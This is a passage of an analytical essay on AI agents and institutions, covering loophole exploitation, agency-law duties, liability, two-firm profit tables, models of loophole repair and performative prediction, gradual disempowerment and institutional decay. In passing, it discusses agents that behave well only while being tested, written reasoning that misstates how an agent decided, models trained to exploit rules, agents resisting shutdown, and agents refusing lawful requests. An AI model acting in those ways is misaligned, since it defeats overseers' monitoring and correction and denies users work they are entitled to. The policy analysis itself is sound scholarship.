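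Respect for purpose also needs a limit, since lawyers properly use favourable readings for their clients. Judge Learned Hand ruled against Gregory before the Supreme Court did, but he also wrote that people may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes as low as possible. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may make any argument that isn't frivolous, including a good-faith argument for changing the law. The lawyer may not lie to the court, and must disclose binding authority against the client if the other side hasn't. An agent that rejected every reading the legislature might have disliked would serve its client worse than an ordinary lawyer.

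In court, an opponent can attack an aggressive reading and a judge can reject it, but a bid in an electricity auction gets no such scrutiny. These rules therefore point to a more modest requirement, under which an agent could use a favourable reading as long as it told the institution what it was doing. JPMorgan's first strategy would probably not have lasted months if the bank had disclosed with every bid that it aimed to collect make-whole payments. Disclosure is also easier to test than an agent's grasp of purpose, though it would do little about well-known loopholes that the legislature hasn't closed, such as product hopping.

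### Loyalty to the principal

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) examines AI through agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A human agent must obey lawful instructions, interpret them as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes ask for clarification. The agent must also tell the principal about important facts, but this duty can conflict with the duty of loyalty, which forbids using a principal's confidential information for anyone else's benefit.

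Under these rules, an agent can refuse an illegal instruction. But an instruction to use a lawful loophole is lawful, so an agent that refused it would be disobedient, and one that reported the loophole to a regulator could be breaching confidentiality. An agent has more discretion when its instructions are vague. An owner who asks for higher profits may not want the agent to use a loophole that would embarrass the firm, so the agent could describe its plan and ask whether to proceed.

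Kolt argues that "single-minded loyalty" to one user is the wrong goal for AI agents because it ignores harm to everyone else. The law already deals with agents who serve several people, such as trustees, who must treat all beneficiaries impartially. That model fits a firm and its regulator imperfectly, since they may want opposite things. Kolt leaves open whose interests an AI agent should serve.

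A lawyer's position is a closer match to an AI agent's. As Kolt and colleagues note, a lawyer has obligations to the client, to the law firm and to the legal system. Clients can find out in advance what a lawyer will refuse to do for them. A developer could likewise publish the limits on its agent, so that any firm using the agent would have accepted them. But a firm that objected to the limits could choose a different agent.

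### Two firms choosing their agents

Suppose two rival firms each choose between a scrupulous agent, which respects the purpose of rules, and an unscrupulous one, which uses any profitable loophole. If only one firm exploits loopholes, it can undercut the other and take its customers. If both do, neither gains customers, and both have to pay to search for loopholes and to comply with the new rules that regulators write in response. The table shows illustrative annual profits.

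| | B uses a scrupulous agent | B uses an unscrupulous agent |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses a scrupulous agent** | A $10m, B $10m | A $5m, B $14m |
| **A uses an unscrupulous agent** | A $14m, B $5m | A $7m, B $7m |

A earns more with the unscrupulous agent whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose it and earn $7 million each, although they would each have earned $10 million if both had chosen scrupulous agents. O'Keefe and colleagues expect similar pressure in the market for agents. Any legal constraint on an agent limits what it can do for its principal, so henchmen would find buyers, and developers would have less reason to build law-following agents.

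Liability changes the choice by attaching an expected penalty to the unscrupulous agent.

| Expected penalty | Gain from being unscrupulous if the rival is scrupulous | Gain if the rival is unscrupulous | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4m | $2m | Both firms are unscrupulous |
| $3m | $1m | −$1m | One firm is unscrupulous |
| $5m | −$1m | −$3m | Both firms are scrupulous |

An expected penalty of $3 million deters a firm from copying an unscrupulous rival, but a firm with a scrupulous rival still gains by being unscrupulous. To deter both firms, the expected penalty has to exceed $4 million. If regulators catch one offender in ten, the fine must exceed $40 million, which a firm with only $20 million couldn't pay.

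If every agent carried an identifier that linked its actions to an owner, regulators could trace offenders more easily. Registration alone wouldn't change the profits from breaking a rule, but if it raised the chance of punishment from 10% to 50%, a fine of just over $8 million would be enough to deter offenders.

A register that showed which kind of agent each firm used would also let the firms discipline each other. Each could use a scrupulous agent until the other switched, and then use an unscrupulous one permanently. The same kind of threat that lets sellers keep prices high could here support good conduct. By the same calculation as for the petrol stations, it works if a dollar received next year is worth at least (14 − 10)/(14 − 7) = 4/7, or about 57 cents, today.

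A common standard that banned unscrupulous agents would leave both firms with $10 million if somebody enforced it. A promise to follow the standard would not be enough, because a firm could still gain $4 million by breaking it. Trading partners could help enforce the standard. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that isn't verifiably law-following. If losing that business cost a firm $5 million, it would have the same effect as a $5 million penalty.

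All these remedies need a legal duty or an agreed standard that covers the conduct. A court can't penalise a firm for using a loophole unless a broader rule, such as a general anti-avoidance rule, makes that use unlawful.

### Who would pay

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines a company whose founder gives AI agents their initial instructions and then leaves them to run it unsupervised. The agents aren't legal persons, and it would be difficult to hold the founder liable for what they do on their own. Kolt warns that applying agency law naively could make this worse. A principal's liability depends partly on their control over the agent, so owners could reduce their liability by supervising less. He would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

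Another option is to make the agent's own money available to victims. Hernandez Delgado compares AI agents to Spanish investment funds, which aren't legal persons but can be sued or fined in their own name and need a regulator's approval before they operate. An AI agent could similarly have a separate pool of money for damages, and substantial retraining could trigger a new review.

The penalty would then compensate victims, but it might not deter the agent. Kolt points out that AI agents don't value money or freedom by default. Training them to value money could put them in competition with their owners, and training them to value freedom could lead them to resist being shut down.

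### Proposals and their status in 2026

In January 2026, Kolt and colleagues found little institutional support for building legal compliance into AI, and no concrete government programme for it. They found California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act somewhat encouraging. Both laws include, among the risks of advanced models, conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This category covers serious crimes but not the use of lawful loopholes.

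Developers must register under the New York law from November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The register covers companies, whereas the proposed agent identifiers would let investigators trace individual agents. Kolt and colleagues still list registration and certification of AI systems as options for policymakers to explore.

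OpenAI's published rules for its models require them to comply with applicable laws, but O'Keefe and colleagues say it is unclear how well deployed systems do so. Most legal tests of AI measure skill at legal work, and the few that measure compliance cover narrow areas, such as European data protection law.

### Private judgment, open models and detection

O'Keefe and colleagues object to value alignment because an agent that refuses lawful requests puts its developer's judgment in place of the law. They cite Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 because Google had tried to make its images more varied. Users could see that mistake, but if an agent silently passed over a lawful deduction, the taxpayer might never find out.

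The danger is greater under an authoritarian government, where even an agent that followed only the letter of the law could help suppress dissent. Developers could reduce the problem by letting an agent refuse only when the rule's purpose is stated in its text or has been declared by a court, and by making the agent tell its user about every refusal. But the agent could then still exploit many newly discovered loopholes.

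Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are harder to deal with. A firm could retrain one to ignore the purpose of rules. The SocioHack researchers trained a small open model that went on to exploit loopholes. If retraining cost $1 million in the two-firm example, using an unscrupulous agent would still be profitable. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss making it illegal to possess or use such agents, and designing AI chips that run only certified agents. Chip controls would work best in large data centres, but small models can run outside them. A standard could still influence big companies, which have auditors and reputations to worry about, even if it had no effect on determined fraudsters.

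Enforcement also depends on detecting violations. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents tested before deployment in government and other high-stakes settings, partly because they accept that regulators may struggle to notice when an agent in use breaks the law. Hernandez Delgado replies that a capable agent may recognise a test and behave well only while someone is watching, and proposes also monitoring agents after release and restricting what they can do.

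Software can automatically record everything it does, which is an advantage over human employees. But Kolt cautions that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually reached a decision. When an agent exploits a loophole, even a complete and accurate record may contain nothing illegal. Investigators may do better to look for odd results, such as a power plant that keeps running while it loses money at market prices.

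## Whether AI aligned with institutions keeps those institutions sound

If AI agents faithfully followed the rules made by courts, legislatures and regulators, their conduct would be only as good as those rules. AI systems also draft lawsuits, set prices and write to regulators, so they would help shape the rules they were supposed to follow.

### How the target can move

The worry has five steps:

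1. Developers align AI systems with what institutions decide, such as laws, rulings and official standards.
2. Institutions base their decisions partly on what participants submit.
3. AI participants supply a growing share of those submissions, and some of them manipulate.
4. Manipulation therefore changes some decisions.
5. Aligned AI systems adopt the changed decisions as their standard, and their conduct affects what the institutions see next.

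Suppose the insurer that paid off the widow and took a weaker claimant's case to appeal wins a ruling that defeats the other 500 claims. AI advisers aligned with the law will correctly tell the remaining policyholders that they are likely to lose. Few of them will sue, so judges will see few cases that might make them reconsider. By giving honest, accurate advice, the advisers together protect a distorted ruling from challenge.

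Human lawyers also turn away clients with hopeless claims. But lawyers disagree about which claims are hopeless, and some will take a case to challenge a ruling they think is wrong. If most people got their advice from two or three AI models, such challenges might be rarer.

There is no well-documented case of the whole loop. The evidence for the third step is mostly counts of AI-written filings and comments, which show little about whether manipulation succeeds.

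A loop like this can also correct itself. An institution is *stable* if a small distortion shrinks over time. Suppose a manipulated rule costs the public $100 million in its first year, and each year's cost is *k* times the previous year's. If *k* is 0.8, the annual cost falls to about $11 million after ten years. If *k* is 1.2, it rises to about $620 million. Imitation and further lobbying by the winners raise *k*, while appeals, press coverage and complaints from the losers lower it. Whether AI makes institutions unstable depends on which of these two sets of forces it strengthens more.

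### Loopholes found and loopholes closed

The simplest model of this contest counts open loopholes. If people find *λ* loopholes a year and each stays open for *T* years, the average number open at any time is

*λ* × *T*.

If two loopholes are discovered each year and each takes two years to repair, four are open on average. If AI raises discoveries to 100 a year and repairs still take two years, 200 are open. To get back to four, the institution would have to repair each loophole in 4/100 of a year, or about 15 days.

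Most regulators can't work that quickly. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* describes how American rulemaking has accumulated so many procedures and legal risks that agencies often avoid updating their rules, a problem lawyers call *ossification*.

The California electricity case gives a rough check on the model. JPMorgan's traders used 12 strategies in about two years, or six a year, and the grid operator took about six months to act against the first. If the others had lasted as long, about three would have been open at once. That number is plausible, but it is a poor measure of the harm. A single strategy that earns millions does more harm than 50 that each earn a few thousand dollars, so a regulator with limited staff could greatly reduce the damage by repairing the costliest loopholes first.

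The model also assumes an endless supply of loopholes. If a statute had only 60, searchers who found 100 a year would find them all in about seven months, and the institution would finish repairing them two years after that. In that case, AI would cause a few bad years but leave the statute sounder.

But repairs can create new loopholes. Suppose each repair opens *r* new ones on average, and people find those too. If *r* is below 1, discoveries will eventually rise from 100 a year to 100/(1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, there will be 200 discoveries a year and, if each repair takes two years, 400 open loopholes. If *r* is 1 or more, both numbers keep growing however fast the repairs are.

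In the long SocioHack runs, Liu and colleagues patched simulated rules for 100 rounds. The model kept finding exploits, but the later ones were usually worth less, which suggests both effects were present. We can't use these runs to estimate *λ* for a real statute, because they measure what a model finds when researchers train it to search, not how many people will search or act on the results.

Finally, repairs will probably take longer as people discover more loopholes. If people find 100 loopholes a year and a legislature can amend only 20 provisions a year, the backlog grows by 80 a year and reaches 400 after five years. Institutions with a fixed capacity for repairs are therefore at much greater risk than the basic formula implies.

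### Adjusting a rule to the responses it causes

A second model comes from machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky will charge more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default. The bank then retrains its model on the new defaults, and the process repeats.

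Let *θ* stand for the model's settings and *D*(*θ*) for the data that result from using them. At each retraining, the bank picks the settings that would have worked best on the latest data. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* measures how strongly people respond. Changing the settings by one unit shifts the data by at most *ε*. The other two numbers describe the *loss*, the penalty for wrong predictions. The loss curves upwards by at least *γ* around its lowest point, so a high *γ* means that one choice of settings clearly fits the data best. *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the settings or the data change.

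Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, which plays the same role as *k*. If *γ* is 1, *β* is 2 and *ε* is 0.4, the distance shrinks by at least 20% each time. If *ε* doubles to 0.8, the upper limit becomes 1.6, and the process might still settle, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender using 18,357 real credit records. Applicants could alter three of their ten recorded characteristics, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when *ε* was small and failed to settle when it was large. In this simulation, halving the effort needed to alter a characteristic doubles *ε*. If AI makes it easier to tailor an application to what the lender rewards, it could therefore keep retraining from settling.

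By analogy, *θ* could be a regulator's rule and *D*(*θ*) the reports and conduct the regulator sees under that rule. The analogy depends on several assumptions that institutions often violate.

The theory requires people to respond gradually, so that a small change in the rule causes only a small change in behaviour. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that the theory assumes this smoothness and doesn't model what participants want. Loopholes often produce sudden jumps in behaviour, because a scheme that fails at one threshold may work just below it. Suppose an agency inspects every factory in the year after it finds widespread cheating, and none in the year after it finds little. If factories cheat only when inspections stop, and the agency learns of the cheating from complaints, it will alternate between the two policies forever.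 Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical version in which retraining flips between 0 and 1 and no stable point exists.

Firms must also always respond to the same rule in the same way. This condition would fail if a new AI model let them exploit a rule they had previously obeyed. The regulator might be close to a stable rule when a better model changed which rule was stable.

The institution also needs a clear measure of its own mistakes. In the credit simulation, applicants could change how creditworthy they looked but not whether they defaulted, so the bank eventually learned which loans it had misjudged. A court rarely gets such a signal. If a clever argument leads it to misread a statute, no later event reveals the correct reading, and the mistaken ruling becomes part of the law that AI systems learn to follow.

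A stable result can still be bad. In an example adapted from the same paper, a bank scores two groups of borrowers who would repay 70% and 30% of the time if it treated them alike. Higher scores bring cheaper credit, so each point above or below 50 raises or lowers a group's repayment rate by a quarter of a percentage point. The bank starts with scores of 70 and 30, moves to 75 and 25 after retraining, and settles near 77 and 23. These final scores are accurate, but partly because they made it harder for the weaker group to repay.

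Scores of 90 and 10 would have the smallest average squared error. They exaggerate the difference between the groups, but they push repayment rates to 80% and 20%, which makes borrowers easier to predict. A bank that cared only about prediction would therefore harm the weaker group even more.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape events while making forecasts computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. If an AI system agrees closely with an institution's decisions, it may have influenced them, so we can't assume that it has learned good standards.

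### Whether institutions escape the impossibility theorems

Institutional alignment was partly meant to avoid the problem of combining everyone's preferences into one standard. One objection is that institutions are themselves mechanisms, so they inherit the problem. Where the conditions of Gibbard's 1973 theorem hold, adding an appeal or amendment process doesn't avoid it, because the theorem also covers multi-stage procedures. A firm that can't win under the current rules may try to change them, as Alice did by releasing an AI model she would never use.

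Defenders of institutions can reply that the theorems' conditions often don't hold, because courts demand evidence and markets use payments. Judges also have to give reasons that others can check, and sanctions deter some lies that would otherwise benefit the liar. Institutions can also revise a rule after seeing how people exploit it, whereas the theorems apply to rules fixed in advance.

The objection is right that institutions remain manipulable despite these features. Payments are subject to the limits established by the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, evidence protects a court only while forgery is difficult, and powerful participants can steer how rules are revised.

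But an institution can be open to manipulation and still be stable. In a large market, every trader may misstate their price while the total loss stays tiny. A strategy-proof rule can also be short-lived. Boston's school admissions became strategy-proof in 2005 only because officials chose to change the rules, and they could change them again. The theorems show that manipulation will usually be possible, but stability depends on how much harm it does and how well the institution repairs that harm.

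### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions have served people mostly because they needed people. They call a social system aligned if it broadly gives people what they want, and their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned with people at present, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
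2. People keep them aligned explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI does that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, for instance when a rich industry buys political influence.
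6. In the end people could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need people to pay taxes and staff their offices and armies, which gives rulers a reason to educate and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens.

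Human officials also soften the law when they apply it. A clerk can overlook a trivial error on a form, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. An AI official that always followed orders would remove this safeguard, even if it never made a mistake. Kulveit and colleagues stress that institutions could drift away from people's interests even if every AI system in them followed its instructions exactly. If they are right, aligning AI with institutions would not be enough to keep them sound, and could speed up the drift.

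Kulveit and colleagues argue that healthy institutions won't necessarily correct unhealthy ones, because influence between institutions can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth to shape both policy and culture. A correction can also move the problem from one institution to another. If AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they depend for money on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

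In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People organise against changes they dislike, and such conflicts have often altered the course of technology. He also argues that people respond to their beliefs about a technology as well as to its effects, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. People who fear losing influence could therefore resist long before they lose it.

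This is a serious gap in the argument, though Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They answer that AI could make resistance harder, for example by helping a state predict and stop protests. Jedlička shows that some forces push *k* down, but not that they are strong enough to bring it below 1. He also expects the reaction itself to be disruptive.

The comparison with oil states is suggestive at best. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. A government's dependence on its citizens may matter most while a country is building its institutions, and less once people have the vote and independent courts.

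### Institutional decay

The drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe may leave institutions working efficiently, but for something other than people. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, expect institutions to stop working. They say an institution adapts because the people in it learn from one another, argue about its rules and sometimes defy them. They believe AI undermines this in three ways.

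AI aligned with an institution can still weaken it in three ways. First, staff who hand skilled work to AI get less practice and have less to teach their successors. They become worse at spotting AI's errors just as the institution relies on them to do so. Second, automation hides choices that people ought to debate. If software decides which medical bills an insurer will pay, a patient may learn only that her costs have risen, without being given reasons she could contest. Third, people who work mainly with AI have fewer chances to build trust with colleagues they disagree with.

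Hartzog and Silbey cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile attack, which turned out to be a false alarm. They argue that an AI system has nothing at stake and no reason to challenge its superiors. They expect institutions to become rigid and lose the public's trust without such challenges.

This decay doesn't require anyone to misuse AI or manipulate anything. *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises the argument that, in most cases, AI does the damage while working as intended. Better safeguards against loopholes would therefore do little to prevent the decay. In the first model, *T* would rise because fewer people would know how to repair a rule or feel able to say that it was broken.

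The essay's evidence is weaker than its confident tone suggests. The essay cites a survey in which 42% of people who had received poor AI-generated work from a colleague came to see that colleague as less trustworthy. This supports the point about trust at work, but the survey measures opinions of individuals and doesn't measure whether courts or agencies are failing. Hartzog and Silbey also claim that AI rarely produces truly original ideas, which fits poorly with o1-preview's apparently new tax scheme. If AI can find original ways to attack rules, it may also bring original ideas to repairing them.

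*How AI Destroys Institutions* acknowledges that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time, which makes it hard to tell how much of any future decline AI would have caused. Its most alarming prediction, as quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), is that institutions will dissolve "without rules to mitigate AI's cancerous spread", which leaves open the possibility that good rules could prevent this.

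### AI as judge, clerk or inspector

So far AI has mostly been on the participants' side. When it also works for the institution, it changes how errors get corrected.

AI aligned with institutions could make them much more stable. An AI inspector could read every report on the day it arrived, and software could draft a repair within hours. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to let governments put new regulations into effect almost instantly, which would make a 15-day repair time realistic. But some of the delay in making rules gives people time to object. If a lobbyist got a favourable clause into the draft, it would also take effect within 15 days, and opponents would have only that long to notice it.

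Appeals work best when the second judge doesn't share the first judge's weaknesses. Suppose manipulation corrupts 10% of a court's decisions. The losers appeal half of those, and the appeal judges correct 80% of the ones they see, so 6% of all decisions stay corrupted. If both courts relied on the same AI model, an argument that fooled the first would probably fool the second. If the appeal court corrected only 10% of the bad decisions it saw, 9.5% of all decisions would stay corrupted, and the appeal court would add almost no protection.

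AI judges may also do worst in the cases that matter most for changing the law. An essay on AI as a social technology, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that statistical models give up accuracy in rare situations to do better in common ones, and may not signal when a case is unfamiliar. A model could handle 10,000 ordinary rent disputes well but misjudge the one that raised a new question, and that ruling could affect thousands of later cases.

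If developers also trained the next model on rulings that the current one drafted, successive models would agree with the court more and more often, because the court had been adopting their predecessors' drafts. An error could then survive indefinitely without showing up as a disagreement between the model and the court.

A court could keep an independent check by giving a random sample of cases to human judges who hadn't seen the AI's draft. With 1,000 cases, it could estimate the rate of disagreement between the judges and the AI to within about three percentage points. The sample could miss rare mistakes, but it would show a large drift. The judges would also get regular practice at deciding cases themselves, which partly answers the worry about lost skills.

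Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson propose safeguards for using AI in government offices. A named person would remain accountable for each decision, staff would be able to verify that the software worked, and offices would not use AI where it harmed their legitimacy or their ability to look after the public's interests. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that such safeguards would last, because officials under pressure to save time and money would weaken them. Random checks are somewhat harder to neglect unnoticed, because an outside auditor can see whether a court has done them.

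### New institutions or old law

Gillian Hadfield's work suggests a more hopeful answer. On her account, norms normally change with people's behaviour, and what matters is that a body people recognise decides which changes to accept. The citizens' panels she proposes could do this for AI agents faster than legislatures and with more public authority than developers.

Choosing panel members at random shortly before each decision would protect panels somewhat from manipulation, because lobbyists couldn't cultivate the members in advance. But a panel would still hear arguments, and AI could help the richest participants write the most persuasive ones. The panel's written standards would also have gaps, as any text does. The proposal could reduce *T* considerably, but nobody has tested it against determined AI participants.

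Dickinson would rely on existing law. He argues that the general principles of the *common law*, which judges develop case by case, can deal with new technology because they don't depend on its details. Fraud committed by an AI system, for example, is still fraud. New statutes, by contrast, require legislators to predict how a technology will develop, and established companies often shape those statutes. He cites a Mississippi law that made social networks verify users' ages. Larger companies can comply more easily, but Bluesky, a small network, stopped operating in the state.

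General principles can also speed up repairs, because a judge who finds a scheme fraudulent may block many variations at once without waiting for the legislature. The approach is less convincing where a detailed formula causes the problem, as it did with the make-whole payments. California had to change the formula, although FERC's broad ban helped recover some of the money.

Judges can also respond only to cases that reach them. Dickinson worries about industries capturing legislatures, but a frequent litigant can influence the common law by settling the cases it expects to lose, which keeps them from setting precedent. If AI helps litigants pick those cases more precisely, they could steer the law's case-by-case development more easily. Crowded courts would also slow that development.

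Some people hope that equal access to AI will restore the balance. It should where the main problem is unequal skill, as in Boston's school admissions, but not where one side has more at stake, as the insurer did against the widow.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

These writers disagree mainly about what corrects an institution when it goes wrong. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise the institution's dependence on people, while Hartzog and Silbey emphasise the skill and independence of the people inside it. Hadfield looks to legitimate bodies that can settle new disputes, and Dickinson to general law that judges apply case by case. The table lists observations that would support or weaken each view.

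| View | Would support it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Governments that rely less on taxing workers become less responsive to voters | Voters keep their influence after AI supplies most tax revenue |
| Hartzog and Silbey | Offices that adopt AI revise their rules less often than similar offices that don't | They revise rules sooner, and their decisions hold up under independent review |
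| Hadfield | Citizens' panels reach similar decisions with and without AI lobbying | Panels move towards whoever has the best AI |
| Dickinson | Courts close new loopholes sooner than legislatures or agencies do | Precedents come increasingly from cases that repeat players selected |

Researchers could test some of these soon, for example by giving the same question to 40 citizens' panels and letting an AI lobbyist address half of them. Agencies could estimate *λ* and *T* by recording when each loophole was first used, when officials noticed it and when they closed it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. Those figures would show how much control people had handed over, but not whether institutions were serving them worse.

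Part of the disagreement is about values, so no measurement will settle it. Suppose an AI-run agency made fewer mistakes than its human predecessor and fixed loopholes within days, but citizens could neither understand nor influence its decisions. The agency might be very sound by the definition of stability used here. Kulveit and colleagues would still regard the change as a loss, because people would no longer direct the agency.

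In practice, it can take years to tell whether an institution is stable. A distortion that cost $100 million in its first year would cost $80 million the next year in a stable institution with a *k* of 0.8, and $120 million in an unstable one with a *k* of 1.2. If the cost normally varied by $50 million from year to year, nobody could tell the two apart. After five years the costs would be about $33 million and $249 million, and the difference would be clear. But by then the people who profited from the distortion would have had five years to defend it.
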